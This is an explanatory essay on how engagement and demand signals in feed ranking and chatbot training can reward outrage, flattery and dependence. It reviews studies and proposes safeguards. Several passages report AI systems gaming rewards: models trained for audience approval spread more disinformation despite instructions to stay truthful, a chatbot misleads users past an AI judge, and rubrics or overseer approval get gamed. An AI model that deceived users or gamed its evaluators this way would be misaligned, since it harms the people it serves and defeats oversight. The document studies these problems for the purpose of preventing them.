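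Replies seem to be part of the reason X shows people posts that conflict with their values. They made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but people often replied to such posts, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. Epstein described the result as a "feedback loop of outrage baiting" in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The pattern was stronger for Democrats. But the study was observational, so it can't prove that people's replies changed their feeds. Epstein also acknowledges that Democrats may see more posts they dislike because X carries more right-wing content.

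Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed with the diagnosis. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait, and that the company knew replying angrily led people to see more of it. X had since given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. 404 Media quotes no data to support that estimate. The boost in the published code is also smaller than 15x. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which quadruples it.

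Suppose the photo in the earlier example comes from a friend and the insult comes from a stranger. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so the insult scores 0.13. The boost raises the photo's score from 0.075 to 0.15, which puts it above the insult. But if a friend posts the insult, it scores 0.62, about four times as much as the photo. The change pushes strangers' arguments down the feed, but a furious reply to a friend still counts as a reason to show more.

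Outsiders can't confirm that X's live feed uses the published weights, and platforms often change them.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Internal documents from Facebook, now Meta, record what staff saw after the company gave more weight to comments and reactions. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. He presented this as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that, according to the documents, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

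Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and scored it in points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Other multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Staff had little more than a month to choose the first weights, and CNN quoted an internal note in which someone asked how they could do that rigorously in the time.

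That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles about animals and self-care struggled. His example was a post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have earned the post as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

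Peretti had a stake in this, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But political parties told Facebook something similar. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these attacks got the most engagement and "you use what works". These are the parties' own explanations, and it is easier for them to blame an algorithm than to admit they chose to be negative. Still, publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own analysis.

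By the company's figures, the change partly worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in a Facebook survey that summer, many users thought the quality of their feeds had got worse. A company can therefore accept people spending less time on its site and still promote conflict, if it rewards another kind of engagement that conflict produces.

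Staff proposed several remedies, including removing a boost for posts that the system expected to attract comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests on political and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When the team asked to extend the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to an internal memo, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI was the metric whose side effects the change was meant to correct.

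### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced emoji reactions, including "angry", in 2016. It gave each reaction five times the value of a like because it reasoned that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response (Nieman Lab, 2021). An angry reaction therefore raised a post's score as much as a heart did.

Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that a Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

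Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction to four times that of a like in 2018, lowered all the reactions to one and a half times a like in early 2020, and set the angry reaction to zero later that year. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change, which suggests that the extra weight on anger had done little to increase activity. Merrill and Oremus took these findings from internal documents, so outsiders can't check how the company measured them.

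Anger isn't always a sign of a bad post. People may use the angry emoji on a report about a corrupt official or a polluted river, and a feed that buried every infuriating post would hide some important news. Setting the emoji's weight to zero avoids this problem better than a penalty would, because anger then neither helps nor hurts the post. Facebook also experimented with other fixes. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, catalogues documents that include a plan to stop bullying and engagement bait from counting towards MSI.

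The company disputed how much the 2018 change mattered. A spokeswoman told CNN that it was no "sea change", since Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested various versions. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the algorithm for those divisions, but staff made a narrower claim in their memos. They wrote that the new weights made angry posts travel further and gave publishers a reason to write more of them.

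### How much hostility ranking adds

The Facebook documents can't separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues addressed this by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

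The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations. The last four rows cover political tweets only.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Tweet expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet expresses hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

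Users said they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave users happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on retention and happy people might be more likely to return. Users did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The team then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they most wanted to see, and it contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. It may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, but Pandey and Milli caution that each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half picked by the engagement algorithm. Some users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if their choices had included any.

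This is strong evidence that Twitter's algorithm selected angrier posts than people would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow. But the study tested the whole algorithm, so it can't show how much of the anger came from the weight on replies. It also recorded how people felt about each tweet just after reading it, which is weak evidence of how they would feel a month later.

### Whether readers become more hostile

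Several experiments have changed people's feeds and then measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate their feelings towards each party from 0 to 100, then subtract the other party's rating from their own party's.

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
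| Meta election studies | Facebook and Instagram feeds put in date order, or stripped of reshares or some like-minded sources | About 3 months in 2020 | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down the X feed | 10 days | 2.1 points lower |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks in 2023 | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months in 2024–25 | 1.5 points lower |

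The best-known evidence that ranking matters little comes from studies that academics ran with Meta's cooperation and published in 2023. Replacing the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but did not detectably change their political attitudes.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded, without the platform's help. The extension moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts became slightly warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became slightly colder.

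*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to three platforms and 9,386 people during and after the 2024 American election. It tested five rankings, some of which promoted posts that might appeal across party lines (bridging-based ranking). On average, the rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or 1.5 points. American polarization has risen by about that much every two and a half years, though some of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The rankings did not reduce support for partisan violence or increase empathy for the other side.

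An effect this small could be partly luck, especially as the team tested ten main outcomes. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one in Piccardi's experiment. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The version that only promoted constructive posts had no clear effect, although the difference between the two versions could also be due to chance.

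The new rankings barely changed how much people used the platforms. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Ranking posts for engagement may therefore fail to maximise even time spent. Users reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. In a related experiment, a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before (Northwestern University, 2026).

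### Switching an algorithm on and switching it off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found reason to doubt that switching an algorithm off shows what effects it has had. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the team could study the effects of starting and stopping the algorithm separately.

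People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who moved the other way did not change their views.

Part of the explanation seems to be which accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People new to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still have appeared in a chronological feed. Long-time users may have followed such accounts years ago, so switching the algorithm off changes less than expected. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain Meta's results. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who don't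 in ways the study couldn't measure.

The posts the algorithm selected had attracted about five times as many comments as those in the chronological feed (722 on average, compared with 145), but the study found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. The experiment is better evidence that feeds can change people's political opinions than that feeds make them hate each other.

### Why the results differ

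The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. The large effects in Milli's audit are compatible with tiny effects on attitudes, because a tweet can make someone angry for a minute without changing how they feel about their political opponents.

The studies also changed the feeds in different ways. A chronological feed still includes every hostile post from the accounts a person follows, and it changes many other things at once. Piccardi's team moved the hostile posts themselves, so it was more likely to detect their effects. Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry reaction before the Meta studies, so the studies tested a milder algorithm than the one staff had complained about in 2018.

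The figures from Gauthier and colleagues imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations for the effect of switching the algorithm on, using a combined measure of polarization and party loyalty. Their study could therefore have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

None of these experiments could capture what the Polish and Spanish parties described. If a few thousand people get a gentler feed, politicians and publishers still write for the millions who don't. Changing everyone's feed would alter which posts reach the most people, and politicians and publishers might write differently in response. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits would then be larger. They also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Both are good reasons to think the experiments underestimate the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

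Conflict can also arise with very little ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simulated network in which language models played users who could post, repost and follow one another. Although no system predicted what each user would react to, the network developed partisan echo chambers, a small elite that got most of the attention, and an advantage for more extreme voices. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme voices.

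The simulation suggests that removing engagement ranking would leave some of the problem, because people's own reposts and follows also reward whatever provokes a reaction, but it doesn't show that ranking is harmless. The language models playing partisans may also exaggerate how real voters behave, and the simulation measured whose posts spread, not how bitterly people argued.

### Models trained to win an audience

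A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a text generator can learn to write posts that win engagement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences of shoppers, voters and social media users, all played by a language model. The models produced competing messages, the audience chose between them, and training made the models more likely to write messages like the winners.

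| Setting | Gain from training | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The process automates what the Polish party did by hand when it noticed which posts spread widely and wrote more like them.

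The percentages are relative, so they can make rare problems look common. A rise of 188.6% nearly triples the rate of disinformation, but if 1 post in 100 contained it at the start, fewer than 3 in 100 would afterwards. The audiences were also simulated, and real voters might punish a candidate for lying. Of the behaviours in the table, only populist rhetoric, which sets ordinary people against an elite, is close to conflict. In this experiment, the evidence that competition for approval makes models less truthful is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more quarrelsome.

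### Whether chatbots provoke arguments with their users

A chatbot could in principle increase engagement by being annoying. Under the simplest version of Chai's training label, a response counts as good if the user sends another message. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong date for a film. The user corrects it twice, the chatbot insists both times that it was right, and the user then stops replying. The first two of the chatbot's three responses count as good, and only the last counts as bad.

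No published experiment appears to show that training on replies or session length makes chatbots argue more with their users. The nearest evidence is the study of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, in which anger helped to explain why people sent more messages, some of them complaints, after a chatbot tried to stop them leaving. But the researchers chose the chatbot's replies, so the experiment shows that annoyance can raise a message count without testing whether training would lead a chatbot to annoy people.

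Chatbots may behave differently from feeds. Someone infuriated by a post in a feed will probably blame the person who wrote it, while someone infuriated by a chatbot will blame the chatbot and may leave. People who argue on social media also have an audience to impress, whereas few people see a quarrel with a chatbot. Most of the documented failures involve chatbots agreeing too much, which training on ratings has tended to cause.

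A chatbot that agrees too much could still produce conflict between the user and other people. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants whose chatbot took their side were less willing to repair a relationship. If a quarrel continues as a result and the user returns for more advice, the company records another visit. Nobody has tested whether this happens often enough to affect a product's engagement metrics.

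A company could look for disputes in its logs by separating messages that ask for something new from messages that correct or complain about the last answer. Cursor does something similar for its coding agent and treats dissatisfied follow-ups as a negative signal, whereas a reward based on the number of messages would increase with each one.

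## Training without engagement or demand in the reward

A company can avoid rewarding quarrels and dependence by leaving engagement and demand out of the reward. But it then loses a lot of information and needs another way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

### The case for keeping the metrics

Usage data costs almost nothing to collect, while surveys produce orders of magnitude less data. A platform may have millions of clicks on cookery videos and only a few hundred survey answers about them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out this difference in volume, but they also use a model to show how session length can mislead.

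People also keep using engagement-ranked feeds more than the alternatives. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and returned less often. In Twitter's experiment, which began in 2016, users on the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The lasting gap may suggest that ranking doesn't work only by tricks, since people might have tired of those. But content that leaves people wanting more could also produce a lasting gap, and the ranked feeds also used quality filters.

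A company that doesn't train on engagement or demand often relies on paid raters, who may not want what users want. Cunningham and colleagues note that software trained on outside raters' idea of harassment can miss what users experience as harassment, which may depend on who sent the message. A rater would have similar trouble judging whether a chatbot's blunt reply was cruel or what the user needed.

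Ignoring how much people use a product can also be paternalistic. Someone who enjoys an hour of role-play every evening may not want a company to decide that less would be better for them. This is a good reason to let people have what they choose, but a weaker reason to train on their choices, because a company can offer role-play without training the model to make people use it more.

Defenders of engagement metrics can also reply that some are better than others. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. Participants in the workshop likewise thought signals requiring effort, such as bookmarking a post, were more valuable than a quick like, though by "valuable" they meant better for retention.

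### Asking people what they think

Many platforms ask a small random sample of users about a single item, for example whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. The platforms get too few answers to rank every item from them directly, so they train a model to predict how each user would answer about each item, and add the prediction to the ranking score. For a chatbot, a similar prediction could serve as the reward.

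Random sampling makes these surveys hard to rig from outside. An organised group can like a post thousands of times, but it can't make the platform survey its members about that post. The answers also contain information that engagement data lacks. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

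The predictions are often poor, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The models also tend to use engagement as an input, so if people usually comment on posts they consider worth their time, an angry comment thread can still raise a post's predicted score.

Companies can also influence the result through how they word the question, since people answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Another company could look for a question whose answers matched its engagement figures.

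An immediate answer can't reflect anything the user learns later. Some platforms therefore ask about the last session when a person next opens the app, which gives people time to regret the session but misses those who never return. A chatbot company could ask a tenant a month later whether the landlord had repaid the deposit.

Broad questions about well-being are harder to use because they are far too slow and noisy for scoring individual outputs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Under the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 6,300 answers in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01.

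Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys for diagnosis instead. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. It can also survey people after sessions of different lengths to see whether longer sessions left them happier.

Surveys don't solve the problem of flattery. The gullible users in the therapy simulation by Williams and colleagues gave harmful answers high ratings, and they would presumably have said in a survey that the conversation was worth their time.

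### A survey question that predicts return visits

A survey can also bring retention back into the reward. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Meta asked users of a video feed how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one shown. Meta collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries.

The team judged the question by whether adding the answers to a model improved its predictions of who would come back the next day. The model already included each person's past use, their activity that day and the video they had seen.

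| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Likely to return for more posts like this | 83.0% |
| Video was worth your time | 78.0% |
| Video matched your interests | 78.2% |

Meta then trained a second model to predict the chance *p* that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video, and adjusted the ranking:

- If *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus to the video's score.
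- If *p* is below 0.38, subtract a penalty that grows as *p* falls.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

The team judged the questions by whether they helped to predict return visits. "Worth your time" did not, so it was the weaker question by that standard, but it comes closer to measuring whether people are glad they watched. Someone who opens the app every night against their better judgement can truthfully say they are very likely to return. A question that led the most frequent visitors to admit regret would do badly on this test, however much their answers revealed about their welfare.

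The change appeared to improve the feed. In a 14-day A/B test, reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. The survey therefore helped more with removing unwanted videos than with bringing people back. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run value for users, although the paper's subtitle is *Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems*.

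Other companies may filter their surveys in a similar way. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Such a correlation helps staff argue for surveys inside a company, but it also gives the company a reason to drop surveys that don't correlate with retention.

### Settings and instructions

People can also tell a system directly what they want, by blocking a topic or asking to see less of something. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) says that, where the data exists, such controls are the most robust way to understand what users value over the long term. A platform can just apply the setting, or it can use "see less" as a negative example in training. When Facebook used clicks on the X in the corner of a post to help predict dislikes, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory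 content fell by 8–10%.

On most platforms, though, only a few percent of people use any control beyond following accounts. Defaults can also matter more than preferences. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A company can therefore offer a control, make it hard to find, and point to low use as evidence that people are happy. One platform increased participation up to tenfold with better prompts and placement.

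Some users also manipulate controls, reporting or blocking posts to make them less visible to other people. Platforms therefore cap the influence of these signals or give less weight to people who misuse them.

A chatbot makes controls easier to use because people can write what they want in plain words. A student might tell it to give hints and never the full answer, then demand the answer when the homework is due. A company that trains the chatbot to follow instructions must decide which instruction counts. If it always rewards obeying the latest one, the control won't do much for people who struggle with self-control.

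### Experts and written principles

Experts can see problems that users can't, such as a missing clause in advice about a lease. Google pays raters to label search results according to written guidelines. For a chatbot, raters or another AI model can compare responses against written principles, and a reward model can learn from their choices. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians to write rubrics for evaluating complex conversations, but it doesn't say whether the rubrics also enter the reward.

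Favouring quality over engagement may reduce usage less than a company fears. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and then rose. Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. A company that judged either change by a short A/B test would have chosen the lower-quality feed.

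A system can game expert judgement by learning what pleases the judge. In the simulated booking task, the chatbot found ways of misleading users that the AI judge let through. Rubrics can be gamed too. If physicians award a point for recommending professional help, the chatbot can earn it by recommending a therapist to everyone who mentions a bad day. Askell and Carlsmith warn in Claude's constitution, without experimental evidence, that training on such a rule could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about helping the person.

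Very broad principles may miss the problem. Anthropic's reward model for helpful, honest and harmless responses did little to reduce disempowering answers when Sharma and colleagues tested it. The company also writes the principles and chooses the experts, so users have to trust it to put their interests ahead of its own.

### Approval from opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on different sides approve of. In a simple version with two groups,

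bridging score = (share of group A that approves) × (share of group B that approves)

The shares in this example are invented, and the groups are the same size.

| Post | Group A approves | Group B approves | Average approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on group B | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 0.03 |
| Plan to repair a bridge both groups use | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |

Ranking by average approval would put the attack first, but bridging gives the repair plan three times the attack's score. Because the formula multiplies the shares, enthusiasm on one side can't make up for hostility on the other. The score could serve as a reward for a text generator, with predicted approval in place of real votes.

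The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, formerly Birdwatch, where users write corrections to posts and the system favours notes supported by people who usually disagree. Twitter's researchers found that people rated these notes as more helpful and that the notes did more to correct false beliefs. In a 2020 internal study, Facebook found less bullying and more respectful language in comments that a politically mixed audience had engaged with. This was a correlation, so it doesn't show how people would write if Facebook rewarded approval from mixed audiences. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested in 2024–25, which included bridging, together made users slightly less polarised.

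People could game the score by running accounts that pretend to belong to the other side. Writers could also stick to bland subjects, and a true but unwelcome report about one group might never reach the other. The choice of groups also matters, because approval from both left and right is weak evidence of how a post treats a minority within either.

Bridging is better suited to reducing conflict than to reducing dependence. A flattering chatbot can please people on every side by privately telling each of them that they are right. Averaging or multiplying the groups' approval makes no difference if they all like the flattery.

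### Removing the incentive to change the user

All these signals can still reward a system for changing people if training adds them up over a long period. Survey scores, for example, can rise either because the videos got better or because people came to expect less. Two training methods aim to remove this incentive.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin by marking certain things as "delicate", meaning that the system should have no incentive to control them. For a recommender, these could be the user's preferences. A video can affect the total reward directly, because the user likes it, or indirectly, because it changes the user and so changes their later reactions. The method counts only the direct effect. In the notation used earlier, where *θ*ₜ is the user's state and *a*ₜ the system's action, training replaces

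*r*(*a*ₜ, *θ*ₜ) with *r*(*a*ₜ, *θ*′ₜ)

where *θ*′ₜ is the state the user would have been in if the system had followed some default policy.

Bob, from the earlier example, hates conspiracy theories until he sees one. Ordinary training scores three theories in a row at −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it rewards the system for converting him. If the default is to show him none, the path-specific score uses the tastes he would have if he had never seen one. Three theories then score −300, and converting him is never rewarded.

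This requires someone to decide what counts as delicate and what the default is. If the default is an existing feed that maximises engagement, whatever that feed does to people will count as normal in training. The company also needs a causal model to estimate how an unchanged Bob would have reacted. It can't get this estimate from its logs, because the recorded clicks come from the real Bob, who may already have changed. Data from users whom the company excludes from design changes could help.

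The method also removes only the reward for changing people, so a chatbot that writes all of a student's essays could still weaken their writing as a side effect. If writing skill is on the delicate list, training doesn't reward the chatbot for improving it.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", takes a different approach. Training scores each action as soon as the system takes it:

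score = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects

Later rewards don't count towards the score. Training therefore doesn't reward a long strategy whose benefits the overseer can't see, but the system can still learn to prepare for the future in ways the overseer approves of.

This could help the assistant that teaches. In the earlier example, training over several weeks favoured the assistant that solved tasks. Under the new rule, both assistants earn 1 point for this week's session. If the overseer adds 0.5 points for teaching because the user wants to learn, the assistant that teaches earns 1.5 points and the other earns 1.

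The overseer must recognise a good action before its effects appear, which is difficult when the action is praise or emotional support. The system can also game the approval, for instance with answers that look educational but teach nothing. *MONA* accepts that single-step hacks remain possible, but argues that they are easier to address than multi-step ones. Both halves of the score must also exclude engagement. Training the overseer to predict return visits would bring retention back into the reward, as Meta's survey did.

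A company could undo either method by choosing between versions based on retention, because a version that happened to change its users in ways that increased retention would win the A/B test. No company appears to have reported using either method to protect the users of a feed or chatbot.

### What companies say they train for

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such friends because they add something to their lives, not out of compulsion. The constitution says Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance against a person's interests. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to rely on.

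These passages describe how Claude should behave, and the constitution plays a crucial part in its training, according to Askell and Carlsmith. But they don't show whether user ratings or return visits also enter the reward or affect which version ships. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people using Claude, which the constitution describes as central to the company's commercial success.

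In its August 2025 statement on ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that its interests match its users' because people ChatGPT helps will want to keep subscribing. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback since the GPT-4o update, but didn't explain how. Four months later, Sam Altman called for better use of user signals in his "code red" memo.

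OpenAI makes a more specific promise in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises the section "No other objectives" as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI last updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to this commitment.

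The scope of the promise depends on what "non-beneficial" means. OpenAI treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, so it could regard a version that brings people back more often as better for them. Training on return visits might then be compatible with the promise, even if some people came back because they had become dependent.

Outsiders can check some of this by comparing successive versions of the published documents and testing whether the models behave as described. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI released for this purpose. Such tests can show that a chatbot flatters people, but not which reward made it do so. OpenAI describes "No other objectives" as a commitment that goes beyond directly measurable behaviour, and says that the Spec is not a complete account of its training. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's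 behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in the reports it publishes with new models, but that promise also concerns behaviour rather than the rewards used in training.

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the ranking weights for their feeds, their measures of long-term value, and the metrics they use to judge product teams. A chatbot company could similarly publish every user signal in the reward, the weight of each, and the figures it uses to decide which version to ship. Han and colleagues did part of this for Meta's experiment with heart reactions by giving the exact weight on hearts in each version.

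## Using engagement and demand only as pass-or-fail checks

A company that keeps return visits out of the reward still needs to know if a new version is driving people away. It can use the rate of return visits as a pass-or-fail check, which can block a version but does not rank the versions that pass. If two versions pass and one brings users back 5% more often, the company ignores that difference and chooses between them on other grounds, such as accuracy, cost or the opinion of expert testers.

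The proposal also keeps the metric out of training. A metric is a more reliable warning if the model hasn't been trained to raise it. Meta's Han and colleagues suggested blocking versions that would earn fewer hearts, but they also trained on predicted hearts.

### Floors, ceilings and harm checks

| Gate | What trips it | What the company does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Use falls below a set level | Holds the version back | A product people use because they depend on it |
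| Ceiling | Use rises sharply | Investigates the rise | Dependence that grows slowly over many releases |
| Harm check | The version fails a direct test, such as one for emotional reliance | Holds the version back | Harms outside the test |

A floor on engagement can catch a bug that stops messages from loading, or a chatbot so cautious that people give up on it. The floor has to be fairly low, because better service can reduce use. If a new version answers in one message what used to take three, a floor on message counts would block the improvement. A floor on the share of people who return each week is safer, but it could still block the teaching assistant in the earlier example, whose users came back less often.

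A sharp rise in use may have a harmless cause, such as a faster app, so exceeding a ceiling should lead to a review rather than an automatic block. Chai's 70% increase in conversation length would have exceeded almost any ceiling. Reviewers could then read a sample of conversations, ask users whether the extra time was worth it, and check whether many users were talking a little more or a few were talking far more.

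Harm checks don't depend on usage figures, but they can still reward over-service if their designers are careless. HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, tends to score longer answers higher because they have more chances to meet its criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In the professional version of the test, the adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters, which lowered its score from 64.1 to 60.5.

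### Ranking and gating in numbers

An invented example shows how much difference a gate can make. Suppose that a company's candidate versions vary in helpfulness and in hook, meaning whatever brings people back without helping them. The two qualities are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The engagement metric mixes them equally:

metric = (helpfulness + hook) ÷ √2

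Dividing by √2 gives the metric a standard deviation of 1 as well. On average, a version that scores one point higher on the metric is 0.71 points higher in both helpfulness and hook.

If the company picks the best of 20 versions by the metric, the winner will score 1.87 on average, and its hook will be about 1.32 above the mean. If the company instead only requires a score no lower than one standard deviation below the mean, about 84% of versions pass, with an average score of 0.29. Choosing among those on unrelated grounds raises hook by about 0.20.

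| How the company chooses | Average rise in helpfulness | Average rise in hook |
|---|---|---|
| Highest metric of 20 versions | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Above the floor, then on unrelated grounds | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Within one standard deviation of the mean, then on unrelated grounds | 0 | 0 |
| Above the floor, then the best of 20 on a perfect test of helpfulness | 1.87 | Less than 0.01 |

The floor removes most of the hook, but it removes just as much of the gain in helpfulness. Gating therefore serves users poorly unless the company has another way to recognise a helpful version. Even an imperfect measure can work. If it correlates at about 0.7 with true helpfulness, the company gains as much helpfulness as it would by ranking on the metric, while hook rises by less than 0.05. With a correlation of 0.2, about what one platform reported for its predicted survey answers, helpfulness rises by only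 about 0.5, so some companies may not yet have a good enough measure.

The band in the third row treats unusually high and unusually low use alike, so it doesn't raise hook. But it would block a version two standard deviations more helpful than average about 72% of the time, because such versions tend to be popular. This is the main argument for reviewing a sharp rise in use instead of forbidding it.

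These results depend on the assumption that helpfulness and hook are independent. If the most helpful versions also tend to be the hardest to stop using, selecting for helpfulness will also select for some hook, even if the test measures helpfulness perfectly.

### How gates fail

A team whose version fails a check will usually adjust it and try again. Suppose that a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck each time. After ten submissions, the chance that it has passed at least once is

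1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

This can happen without anyone cheating. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each test would have to let harmful versions through only about 1% of the time.

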